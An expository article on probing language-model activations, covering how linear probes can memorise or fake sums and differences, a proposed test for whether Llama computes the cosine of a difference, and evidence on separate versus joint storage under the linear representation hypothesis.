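Twelve months and twelve offsets give 144 prompts, far fewer than the 4,096 weights of a probe on Llama. If the 144 activation vectors are linearly independent, the probe can match any 144 targets exactly, including random numbers.

Purely additive encodings would prevent this, because they allow at most 23 independent readouts (12 + 12 − 1), none of which correlates with cos(α + β) over the full set of prompts. But real activations also contain small differences specific to each pair, and a probe with thousands of weights can magnify them.

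A probe can sometimes pass a test on new prompts by memorising answers. Suppose a dataset contains five wordings of a question about August and six months. A random split will probably put some wordings in the training set and others in the test set, so the probe can identify the pair and output the answer it learned. To prevent this, the researcher must hold out every wording of the pair, while keeping August and six months in the training data as parts of other pairs.

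*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes measuring memorisation by also training the same probe on arbitrary labels. Here the researcher could assign a random number to each of the 144 pairs and test the probe on new wordings of those pairs. If the probe predicts the random numbers, it must be recognising the pairs.

When the researcher does hold out whole pairs, separate encodings should produce a negative R². Over the full set, the values of cos(α + β) for any one month average to zero. If the held-out value is positive, the remaining values for that month average slightly below zero, which pushes the probe's prediction in the wrong direction. With a separate entry for every month and every offset, and one pair held out at a time, an unpenalised probe gets

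R² = 1 − (144/121)² ≈ −0.42

With only the two circles, the score is −0.07, and penalizing the weights brings either score closer to zero. A negative score in this test is therefore not evidence that the probe is faulty.

### Represented is not computed

A quantity can pass all these checks even if the model doesn't use it to compute the answer. *Represented Is Not Computed* tests this on digit extraction, where a transformer must find digit D of a number N in base B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient N/B^D is 15.94, and the answer is 15.

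The researchers trained three small transformers on numbers N up to 999 and bases B from 2 to 30. Each transformer had 10 layers and 384 activations per position. The transformers answered 99.83 per cent of questions correctly on pairings of N and B held out from training.

Linear probes seemed to find every step of the formula:

| Quantity | Best probe R² | R² from N, B and D themselves |
|---|---|---|
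| B^D | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N/B^D | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Whole part of N/B^D | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The probes recover the first three quantities best at the token for D in the first few layers, and the answer best at an output token in the last layer. A person would work through the formula in the same order.

The right-hand column is a weak baseline because it allows only a linear effect of each input. A fairer baseline would sum arbitrary functions of each input, as in f(N) + g(B) + k(D). For base-16 questions alone, a sum of functions of N and D could reach an R² of about 0.8 for the quotient. The probes reach 0.96, so the activations probably do contain an interaction between the inputs. The researchers also shuffled their examples before splitting them into training and test sets, so a probe could train and test on the same N and B with different values of D.

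Much of the interaction was present before training, and probes on the untrained networks sometimes did almost as well as probes on the trained ones. Training closed at most 33 per cent of the gap between the untrained network's R² and a perfect score for the two quotients, but up to 89 per cent for the final answer at the output tokens.

To find out what the output tokens take from the token for D, the researchers first blocked attention between them. Blocking it in layers 4 to 9 had almost no effect, and blocking it in layers 2 to 9 still left accuracy at 91 per cent. When they also blocked layer 1, accuracy fell to 35 per cent. The output tokens therefore depend mainly on information they take from the token for D in very early layers.

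They then replaced all the information that the output tokens read from the token for D with the corresponding information from another prompt. If this information included the quotient, using a prompt with a different N or B should have changed the answer, but it never did. When the other prompt differed only in D, the model gave that prompt's answer in 99.84 per cent of cases. The output tokens therefore get only D from this token, even though a probe can read the quotient from the token's activations.

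This does not prove that the model never divides. A further search for the important connections found that N, B and D reach the output tokens mostly by separate routes. The researchers did not work out how the model combines them there, so it might compute the quotient there. The result also concerns only one route in a small model trained on a single task.

Larger surveys of probe directions found similar results. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined networks that solve sudoku, mazes and abstract puzzles. Linear probes could read many of the task's variables, but removing the probe directions did little more damage than removing random ones. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into sparse features and compared those that matter to a probe with those that matter to the model's output. Removing features that mattered to both changed the output far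 more often than removing the same number that mattered only to the probe. A probe can therefore rely on some features that the model uses and many that it doesn't use. But as with the date probe in Gemma, a removal may do no harm because it leaves another copy of the information intact.

### Why a probe can miss a quantity that the model has formed

A probe can easily use the wrong period, as the probe for the month did when it missed Llama's sum of 14. Cosines with different periods are almost uncorrelated over many cycles, so a period-12 probe detects almost nothing of a strong period-10 signal. Testing a range of periods, as Feucht and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

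Probing at the wrong position or layer can also mislead. The offset reaches the last token of Llama's prompt only at about layer 15, so a probe at an earlier layer would fail on that token even if the model had already processed the question correctly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations at the objects' positions influenced the model's count, although probes could read the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, probes could read the count accurately from the same positions, but changing the activations there no longer affected the output. Choosing the layer with the best probe score would therefore have missed the activations that influenced the count.

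A probe can also fail because it assumes the wrong functional form. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B additions such as 327 + 471 and tried to read the first digit of its answer at the equals sign. A straight-line probe, which predicts the digit as a number and rounds it, did poorly at every layer. A circular probe, a linear classifier with a separate score for each digit, and a small nonlinear network all reached about 92 per cent accuracy in the last few layers.

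The straight-line probe's failure makes the classifier's success more informative. Because the sums are below 1,000, the first digit never wraps from 9 back to 0, so a linear classifier could find it by adding two operands encoded along lines. But a straight-line probe could do the same, since subtracting 0.5 from (a + b)/100 and rounding gives the right digit. Its failure therefore suggests that the classifier was reading a digit the model had already computed. The evidence is not conclusive, because the straight-line probe had only 560 training examples for more than 2,000 weights.

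Sun and colleagues separately checked whether their probes were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, nonlinear probes could read the operands' digits with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy, but probes for the answer did well only in much later layers. If the probes could add, they should have found the answer as soon as the operands were available. This is good evidence that those probes weren't adding, but a nonlinear probe with more training data might learn to add at layer 5.

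Kadlčík and colleagues attribute the low precision that earlier studies reported for number encodings to the use of linear and logarithmic probes, which do not fit wave-like embeddings. Their own sinusoidal probe does not fit the embeddings of OLMo 2 32B either. Štefánik and colleagues therefore treat a probe's accuracy as a lower bound on how precisely a model represents numbers. This bound applies only to the information present in the activations. For a compound quantity such as a sum, part of the accuracy may still come from arithmetic that the probe performs.

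### A test for the cosine of a difference

We can use these problems to design a test of whether a model computes cos(a − b), the cosine of 2π(a − b)/T for some period T. A suitable case is Llama-3.1-8B with prompts such as "73-49=", where both numbers run from 0 to 99. With T = 10, 73 is at 108 degrees and 49 is at 324 degrees. Their difference, 24, is at 144 degrees, so the probe's target is cos(144°) ≈ −0.81.

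The researcher uses prompts for all 10,000 pairs of operands a and b, including those with negative answers. The operands are then independent and cover full cycles of periods 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Period 2 doesn't help because a + b and a − b are always equal modulo 2. Keeping only the prompts where a is larger than b would make the operands dependent, and a probe that only subtracted two line encodings would then reach an R² of about 0.37 at period 100. Dropping the prompts that the model answers wrongly could cause the same problem.

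**Held-out pairs.** At period 10, only the final digits of the two numbers matter, and there are just 100 pairs of final digits. A random split of the 10,000 number pairs would put nearly all 100 digit pairs in both halves, so the researcher holds out 20 digit pairs entirely. If the pair (3, 9) is held out, no training prompt subtracts a number ending in 9 from one ending in 3, though both digits occur in other pairs.

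To compute the **additive baseline**, the researcher fits f(a) + g(b) to the target before looking at any activations, with a free value for each of the 100 possible numbers in each position. The fit's score is the highest that any linear probe could reach if a and b were encoded only separately. The score is zero over all 10,000 pairs. If it is higher on the chosen prompts, the choice of prompts has made part of the target additive.

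An untrained-network control trains the same probes, with a separately tuned penalty, on a copy of Llama with random weights. Adding a probe for cos(a + b) helps because random mixing produces sums and differences equally, while a model that has learned to subtract should represent the difference more strongly than the sum.

**Quadratic probe.** Since cos(α − β) = cos α cos β + sin α sin β, a quadratic probe needs just two products:

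ŷ = (u₁·h + p₁)(v₁·h + q₁) + (u₂·h + p₂)(v₂·h + q₂) + w·h + c

A probe with a fixed number of products has about 20,000 weights for Llama, far fewer than an unrestricted quadratic probe. Lee and Kondor give a theoretical reason to prefer it to a probe that multiplies a few selected activations. Two models can give identical outputs even if their final activations differ by a linear change of coordinates and a shift. A probe with a fixed number of products can be adjusted for such a change, but one that multiplies selected activations generally cannot. They also prove that the only finite-dimensional families of probes that stay the same under every such change are the polynomials up to a given degree, starting with linear probes and then quadratic probes.

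Llama has 32 layers, so probing before and after each MLP gives 64 scores at the last token. Researchers should also probe at the token for b, because Qwen compares two numbers at the position of the second. A jump in score across an MLP identifies that MLP as the source, while a jump between one MLP and the next points to the attention step. The best of so many scores may be partly luck, so researchers should choose where to probe using one set of held-out pairs and report the score on another.

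Patching activations from one prompt into another is an ambiguous test of whether a model has computed a − b, because a subspace that holds both operands would also transfer the answer. Researchers can avoid this by sorting the prompts into ten groups by the remainder of a − b after division by 10 and patching in each group's average activation. Every value of a and every value of b occurs equally often in each group, so if the model encodes the operands separately, the ten averages are identical and patching them in can't change the answer. If the model has computed the difference, moving the activation for "73-49=" from the average for 4 to the average for 6, within the subspace that the probe reads, should change the answer from 24 to 26. The averages should keep their natural size, unlike the circles that Feucht and colleagues enlarged tenfold. Changes of equal size in random directions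 serve as a control.

### What each pattern of results would mean

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Linear probe near or below 0, quadratic probe high | The operands sit side by side and the model has not yet combined them |
| Linear probe low before an MLP and high after it, low in the untrained network | That MLP forms the difference |
| Linear probe almost as high in the untrained network | Random mixing makes the difference readable |
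| Linear probe high on a random split, near or below 0 on held-out digit pairs | The probe has memorised pairs |
| Linear probe no better than the additive baseline | The probe may have assembled its answer from separate encodings |
| Cosine readable, sine not | The model stores the size of the gap without its sign |
| Linear probe high, patching has no effect | Later layers ignore this copy of the difference, or another copy makes up for it |
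| Both probes fail | An operand is missing, or the period, position or form is wrong |

The first pattern could also occur if the model has already combined the operands and stored the difference in a curved form that only the quadratic probe can decode. Patching can distinguish the two explanations. If replacing a alone, in a small subspace, makes the model subtract b from the new value, the operands are still separate at that point.

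A probe for the cosine of a difference can't show whether a model encodes the sign, because cos(a − b) = cos(b − a). A model might compute the size of the difference first and attach a minus sign later. Its circular representation would encode 24 for both "73-49=" and "49-73=", so a cosine probe would succeed. A sine probe would fail, because its target has opposite signs for the two prompts while the encoded value is the same.

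When both probes fail, the first check is whether each operand can be decoded on its own at that position. If both operands are encoded there on circles of the right period, the quadratic probe should have worked, and the most likely cause of its failure is too little training data.

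## What do the results say about the linear representation hypothesis?

Whether a linear probe can recover a sum, difference or product depends on how the model stores the operands together, which the linear representation hypothesis only partly specifies. On its looser reading, each variable has its own small subspace and the contributions of different variables add up. This is a direct sum, in which a second variable adds its own dimensions to those of the first. The main alternative is a tensor product, which has one dimension for each combination of values.

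### Separate and joint storage

Two variables with 12 values each, such as a starting month and a number of months to add, can be stored separately or jointly. Separate storage can use 12 entries per variable, with a 1 for the current value and 0s elsewhere. Each variable's entries sum to 1, so together they vary in 11 + 11 = 22 dimensions. Joint storage has an entry for each of the 144 pairs. These also sum to 1, so they vary in 143 dimensions. The extra 121 dimensions hold the interactions between the variables. With joint storage, a linear probe can express any function of the two variables because it has a separate weight for every pair.

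| Variables | Dimensions, separate storage | Dimensions, joint storage |
|---|---|---|
| Three yes/no features | 3 | 7 |
| Two variables with 12 values | 22 | 143 |
| Five variables with three values | 10 | 242 |

The number of dimensions doesn't always show which kind of storage a model uses. Two separate circles take up four dimensions (cos α, sin α, cos β and sin β), and so does their tensor product (cos α cos β, cos α sin β, sin α cos β and sin α sin β). If both operands cover full cycles, a linear probe on the separate circles can recover each operand but no part of cos(α + β), while a linear probe on the tensor product can recover cos(α + β) exactly but no part of cos α or cos β.

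### Five hidden processes in one sequence

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested which kind of storage small transformers learn. The training sequences came from five hidden processes running in parallel. At every step, each process emits one of three or four symbols, and the five symbols together select one of 432 tokens. The transformer receives only the token, so nothing in its input shows that there are five processes.

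To predict the next token well, the model has to estimate the hidden state of each process. Each estimate consists of three numbers with a fixed total, so it varies in two dimensions. For three of the processes, these numbers are the probabilities of three hidden states. Tracking the five processes separately takes 10 dimensions, while tracking them jointly, with every combination of states, takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Some of these dimensions would hold very little variance. Accounting for 95 per cent of the variance would take 10 dimensions if the processes were tracked separately and 135 if they were tracked jointly.

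The trained networks needed 11, down from about 100 before training. Linear regression recovered all five estimates from the activations. The main networks had only 120 activations per position, too few for full joint storage, but networks with 480, which was enough, gave similar results.

The five subspaces were also nearly perpendicular. When Shai and colleagues varied one process at a time, the dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, and together the subspaces spanned 12. The separation begins in the token embeddings, which have about 12 substantial dimensions, the number needed to represent the five symbols separately (2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3).

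Storing each process's probabilities separately loses no information here because the processes are independent once the tokens are known. If the first process is in state A with probability 0.75 and the second is in state B with probability 0.6, the probability of both is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. But a linear probe can't multiply the two probabilities, so it can recover only the additive part of the joint probability.

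The output layer doesn't need the product either. A token's probability is the product of the probabilities of its five symbols, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms, each depending on the state of one process. Output scores are log-probabilities up to a constant, so an additive function is enough. In the month problems, by contrast, no additive scores can give the right answer for more than 75 per cent of pairs. The experiment is therefore good evidence about variables that a model can keep separate until the output layer, but weaker evidence about operands that it has to combine. The networks may also contain weak interactions in the remaining 5 per cent of the variance, and a probe could amplify these.

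### When separate storage loses information

Shai and colleagues also trained networks on data where storing the estimates separately does lose information. They made this data by replacing some tokens with random ones, without marking which. A random token is uninformative about all five processes at once, so the estimates become correlated.

As a smaller example, suppose two processes are each equally likely to be in either of two states. Half of all tokens are genuine and reveal both states, and the other half are random. When a token indicates a particular pair of states, the chance that it is genuine is 50 per cent, so the probability that both states are as indicated is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. Each state on its own has a probability of 0.75, and multiplying these gives only 0.5625. A model that stored only the two separate probabilities could not recover the joint probability.

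The networks' activations first shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, whatever the share of random tokens. With 20 per cent random tokens, they stayed close to that number. With more random tokens, they later spread into more dimensions and the networks predicted better. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased towards storing estimates separately even when this makes their predictions worse. The networks may instead learn the separate estimates first because these reduce the error most, and learn the correlations later because they reduce it less. Both explanations predict that interactions appear late in training.

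### Processes that influence each other

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri et al., 2026) extended the theory to agents that respond to each other. Each agent is a simple automaton that takes the other's actions as its input. If the agents start out uncorrelated and every action appears in the sequence, an observer can still update the estimate for each agent separately, because the tokens include everything that passes between the agents.

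Transformers trained on two such agents stored both estimates in linear form. Probes on the last layer recovered them with an R² of at least 0.992. The researchers then replaced one agent's estimate with one from another sequence. This closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the original prediction and the ideal prediction for the new combination. Some other processes could not be steered this way.

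In a larger experiment, agents passed messages round a ring, as in the game of telephone. For N agents, separate storage needs at most 8N dimensions and joint storage needs up to 9ᴺ − 1. For five agents, these limits are 40 and 59,048. Capturing 95 per cent of the variance for five agents would take 124 components with joint estimates, about 11 times as many as with separate ones. With three or more agents, the number of components the networks needed was within one of the number expected for separate storage.

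The separation broke down when the researchers removed one agent's actions from the sequence. An unseen action affects both agents, so the estimates of their states become correlated. The ideal estimate grew from 8 dimensions to about 22, and the average number of dimensions the networks used rose from 16 to 27. Even with every action visible, the networks used about twice as many dimensions as separate storage requires.

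Ehrlich and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only small transformers trained on artificial data. They also prove that any sequence of paired outputs can be described as two agents in a feedback loop, so this description saves dimensions only when the agents are simple. Ordinary text leaves out much of what caused it, so the experiment with hidden actions is perhaps the closer comparison for a language model.

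Evidence from pretrained models suggests that they use both kinds of storage. Llama-3.1-8B holds a starting hour and an offset in nearly separate subspaces before the layer 18 MLP. But Llama-2-13B has directions for the pairwise exclusive-ors of "Alice", "not" and truth. Together with the three features themselves, these account for six of the seven dimensions of joint storage, though the exclusive-ors are weak.

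### Binding content to position

A plain sum of concepts can't distinguish different orderings of the same concepts, which is a more basic limitation than missing interactions. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of "cats chase dogs". If the sentence's representation were just the sum of three word vectors, "dogs chase cats" would have the same one. Likewise, 4 − 7 would be indistinguishable from 7 − 4.

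One remedy is to pass the two items through different matrices and store Ax + By, which *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* calls additive matrix binding. This is the same formula as for two separately encoded operands, Uφ(a) + Vφ(b). It keeps track of which operand is which but contains no term that combines the two multiplicatively or in any other non-additive way.

Another remedy is the tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. It multiplies each piece of content (the filler) by its position or function (the role), then adds the results. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write the sequence 2, 1, 7 as

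f₂ ⊗ r₁ₛₜ + f₁ ⊗ r₂ₙ𝒹 + f₇ ⊗ r₃ᵣ𝒹

where f₂ is the vector for the number 2, r₁ₛₜ is the vector for the first position, and ⊗ means that every entry of one vector multiplies every entry of the other.

This representation multiplies the representation of each number by that of its position and then adds the results, so despite its name it does not store the three numbers jointly. Zhang and McCoy studied sequences of six numbers drawn from a set of 20, which requires 120 entries if there is one for each combination of number and position, but 64 million if there is one for each possible sequence. Since the positions are fixed, the representation is a sum of terms that each depend on only one number. A linear probe can recover each number from it, but if every pair is equally common, the probe can recover nothing about whether the first two numbers are equal.

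Zhang and McCoy use this structure to derive linear probes without training them. They fit the fillers, the roles and an output matrix to a model's activations. A probe for one position then inverts the output matrix, multiplies by a vector that keeps one role and cancels the others, and compares the result with each filler. These steps are all linear, so they combine into a single matrix. The derived probes were about as accurate as trained ones, and in some recurrent networks both kinds did badly at the same positions. Because probes for different positions share the same fillers, their success suggests that a model uses a common code for a word in different roles.

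The method also worked on sentences such as "the linguist will see the student". At the closing full stop, the fitted structure explained over 60 per cent of the variance in the activations of Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. This structure is additive in the subject, verb and object, so it explains that share without any interaction between them. Interactions may partly account for the rest. In OLMo2-13B, changing the subject by the calculated difference had almost the same effect on the model's answers as patching in activations from another sentence.

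### Squares and colours in Othello

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) looked for such a structure in the transformer trained on Othello moves. Ordinary linear probes for the board use 192 directions, one for each possible state (empty, the current player's or the opponent's) of each of the 64 squares. These probes are 99 per cent accurate, but they treat every square as unrelated to the others.

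The new probe first turns the activation h into a matrix B. It then scores the possibility that square s has state c as

score = r_sᵀ B f_c

where r_s is a learned vector for the square and f_c a learned vector for the state, which the paper calls a colour. With 52 dimensions for squares and 2 for colours, the probe also reached 99 per cent accuracy. It has 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes.

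For a fixed square and colour, the score is a weighted sum of the activations, so the structured probe implies an ordinary linear probe for each of the 192 combinations of square and colour. These implied probes closely matched the linear probes that the researchers had trained separately. The match was nearly perfect with 64 dimensions for squares, but a structured probe of that size has enough dimensions to reproduce the linear ones. With 56 dimensions it can't do this, but the probes' directions were still very similar.

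To test whether the structure is more than general redundancy, the researchers compressed the linear probes using singular value decomposition, a standard method. With as many weights as the structured probe, the compressed probes reached only 85 per cent accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours the structured probe, because the researchers trained it for accuracy but compressed the linear probes only after training.

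The vectors for squares give better evidence, because their arrangement reflects the board. About 60 per cent of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belong to its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares, measured in rows and columns, explained 54 per cent of the variance in how similar their vectors were. In a control where random vectors represented the squares and colours, distance still explained 24 per cent, so the probe and the typical positions in Othello games produce some of the pattern on their own.

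Changing a disc in either form of the representation changed the predicted moves almost exactly as the rules require. This shows that the directions affect the model's predictions, but the linear probes passed the same test, so the result doesn't favour the structured description. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model stores squares and colours as separate components.

The structure also doesn't let a linear probe read interactions between squares. The board is represented as a sum of one term per square, like a sequence of numbers in fixed positions. A linear probe can recover who owns the disc on D4, but not whether the discs on D4 and E4 belong to the same player. The model has to compute such relations in a further nonlinear step to find the legal moves.

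### Different readings of the hypothesis

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as several related claims, and the evidence supports some of them much better than others.

The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is that every feature a network uses has its own direction. The circular representations of weekdays and months contradict this. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a version of the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* contrasts the strong claim with a weak one, that some features have directions. Many studies support the weak claim, but it is so loose that hardly any result could refute it.

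The looser reading lies between these two claims and is more useful. The hidden-process experiments and the separate operands in Llama's calendar tasks support it. It is also testable, because an activation that depends on the combination of two variables contradicts it, unless the researcher counts the combination as a further variable.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two parts of the hypothesis. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors, and linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover each feature from that sum. Linear accessibility is much more demanding when a model stores more features than it has dimensions. Doubling the number of features active at once roughly doubles the dimensions needed for nonlinear decoding, but roughly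 quadruples the dimensions needed for linear decoding.

The direction that stores a feature can also differ from the direction a probe uses to read it. Suppose a model stores a along (1, 0) and b along (1, 1), so the activation is (a + b, b). The probe for a is (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry from the first leaves a. The probe for b is (0, 1). Adding the first probe's direction to the activation raises the reading of a by 2 but lowers the reading of b by 1. An accurate probe's direction can therefore be a poor choice for changing one quantity without changing another.

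None of this implies that a linear probe can read everything a model could compute from its stored variables. To make every function of 100 independent yes/no features linearly readable, the activations would need 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 dimensions, far more than any model has. If a model stores a and b on separate circles, the four coordinates satisfy both of Garg and colleagues' conditions, but a linear probe recovers nothing of cos(α + β). The hypothesis predicts this failure if the model hasn't computed the sum. If the model has computed it and stores it in a form that no linear probe can read, the failure counts against linear accessibility.

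### Pressure towards linear form

There are good reasons for a model to make a quantity linear when later components need it. The clearest is the output layer, which computes a weighted sum for each possible token. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, analyse a simplified model where the score of a token y after a context x is f(x)·g(y). The difference between the scores of "king" and "queen" is then

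f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen))

If the odds of "king" over "queen" equal the odds of "man" over "woman" in every context that leaves gender open, the two difference vectors must be parallel within the directions that these contexts span. Jiang and colleagues also show that gradient descent tends to align such difference vectors when a context rules out one of the words.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* points out that these proofs apply only to the last layer. For earlier layers, Garg and colleagues cite a 2022 argument by Elhage and colleagues that a unit in the next layer can select a linearly stored feature in a single step. Attention heads also begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. A quantity that many heads and MLP units need is therefore most useful in linear form.

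This argument applies to the inputs of each step, which may be the operands rather than the compound quantity. Llama's gated units need linear access to the hour and the offset, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's attention heads need linear access to the character count and the line width. The sum or difference need not be represented linearly before that step. If the output layer is nonlinear, as in the experiment on division modulo 97, the answer need not be represented linearly either.

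Whether a model represents a relation linearly may also depend on its training data. The survey reports that GPT-J and OLMo 7B represent relations linearly when the related words, such as countries and their capitals, often occur together in that data. The researchers found no linear representation for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives.

### Curved and bound structure

Curved encodings fit the looser reading, but partly because any set of points lies in some subspace. Knowing that Haiku's character counts lie mostly in six dimensions, for example, doesn't tell us what curve they form. Without a limit on the size of the subspace, even two operands stored jointly would count as a single feature with 143 dimensions, and the hypothesis would no longer predict what a linear probe can read.

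Some encodings differ more clearly from a sum of directions. The survey describes recurrent networks that store token positions in concentric layers. If distance from the centre carries the information, no single direction can represent it.

Linear probes may miss relations between tokens for another reason. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* discusses evidence that models link related words by giving them similar identifiers. In "Alice lives in Laos", the tokens for "Alice" and "Laos" would carry matching identifiers. The identifiers could be different in every prompt, so only a match between them would show that the words are related. A match is an interaction between the two identifiers, so a linear probe on both tokens could recover almost nothing of it, although an attention head could detect it by multiplying them.

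Linear probes can sometimes recover bound structure, however. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) notes that several studies found linear structure in how models bind an entity to an attribute. Zhang and McCoy's fillers and roles also yield linear probes directly if the roles are known in advance. If the role varies, as when a probe must find the number at a position that changes from prompt to prompt, the target depends on the combination of position and content, and the probe would need different weights for each position.

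The survey therefore argues that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, location, feature and dataset. The choice of feature matters in the Othello model, where, according to the survey, linear probes reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy when classifying discs as black or white, but 99 per cent when classifying them as the current player's or the opponent's. Location also matters in Llama, where the ordinary sum becomes readable several layers before the answer month.
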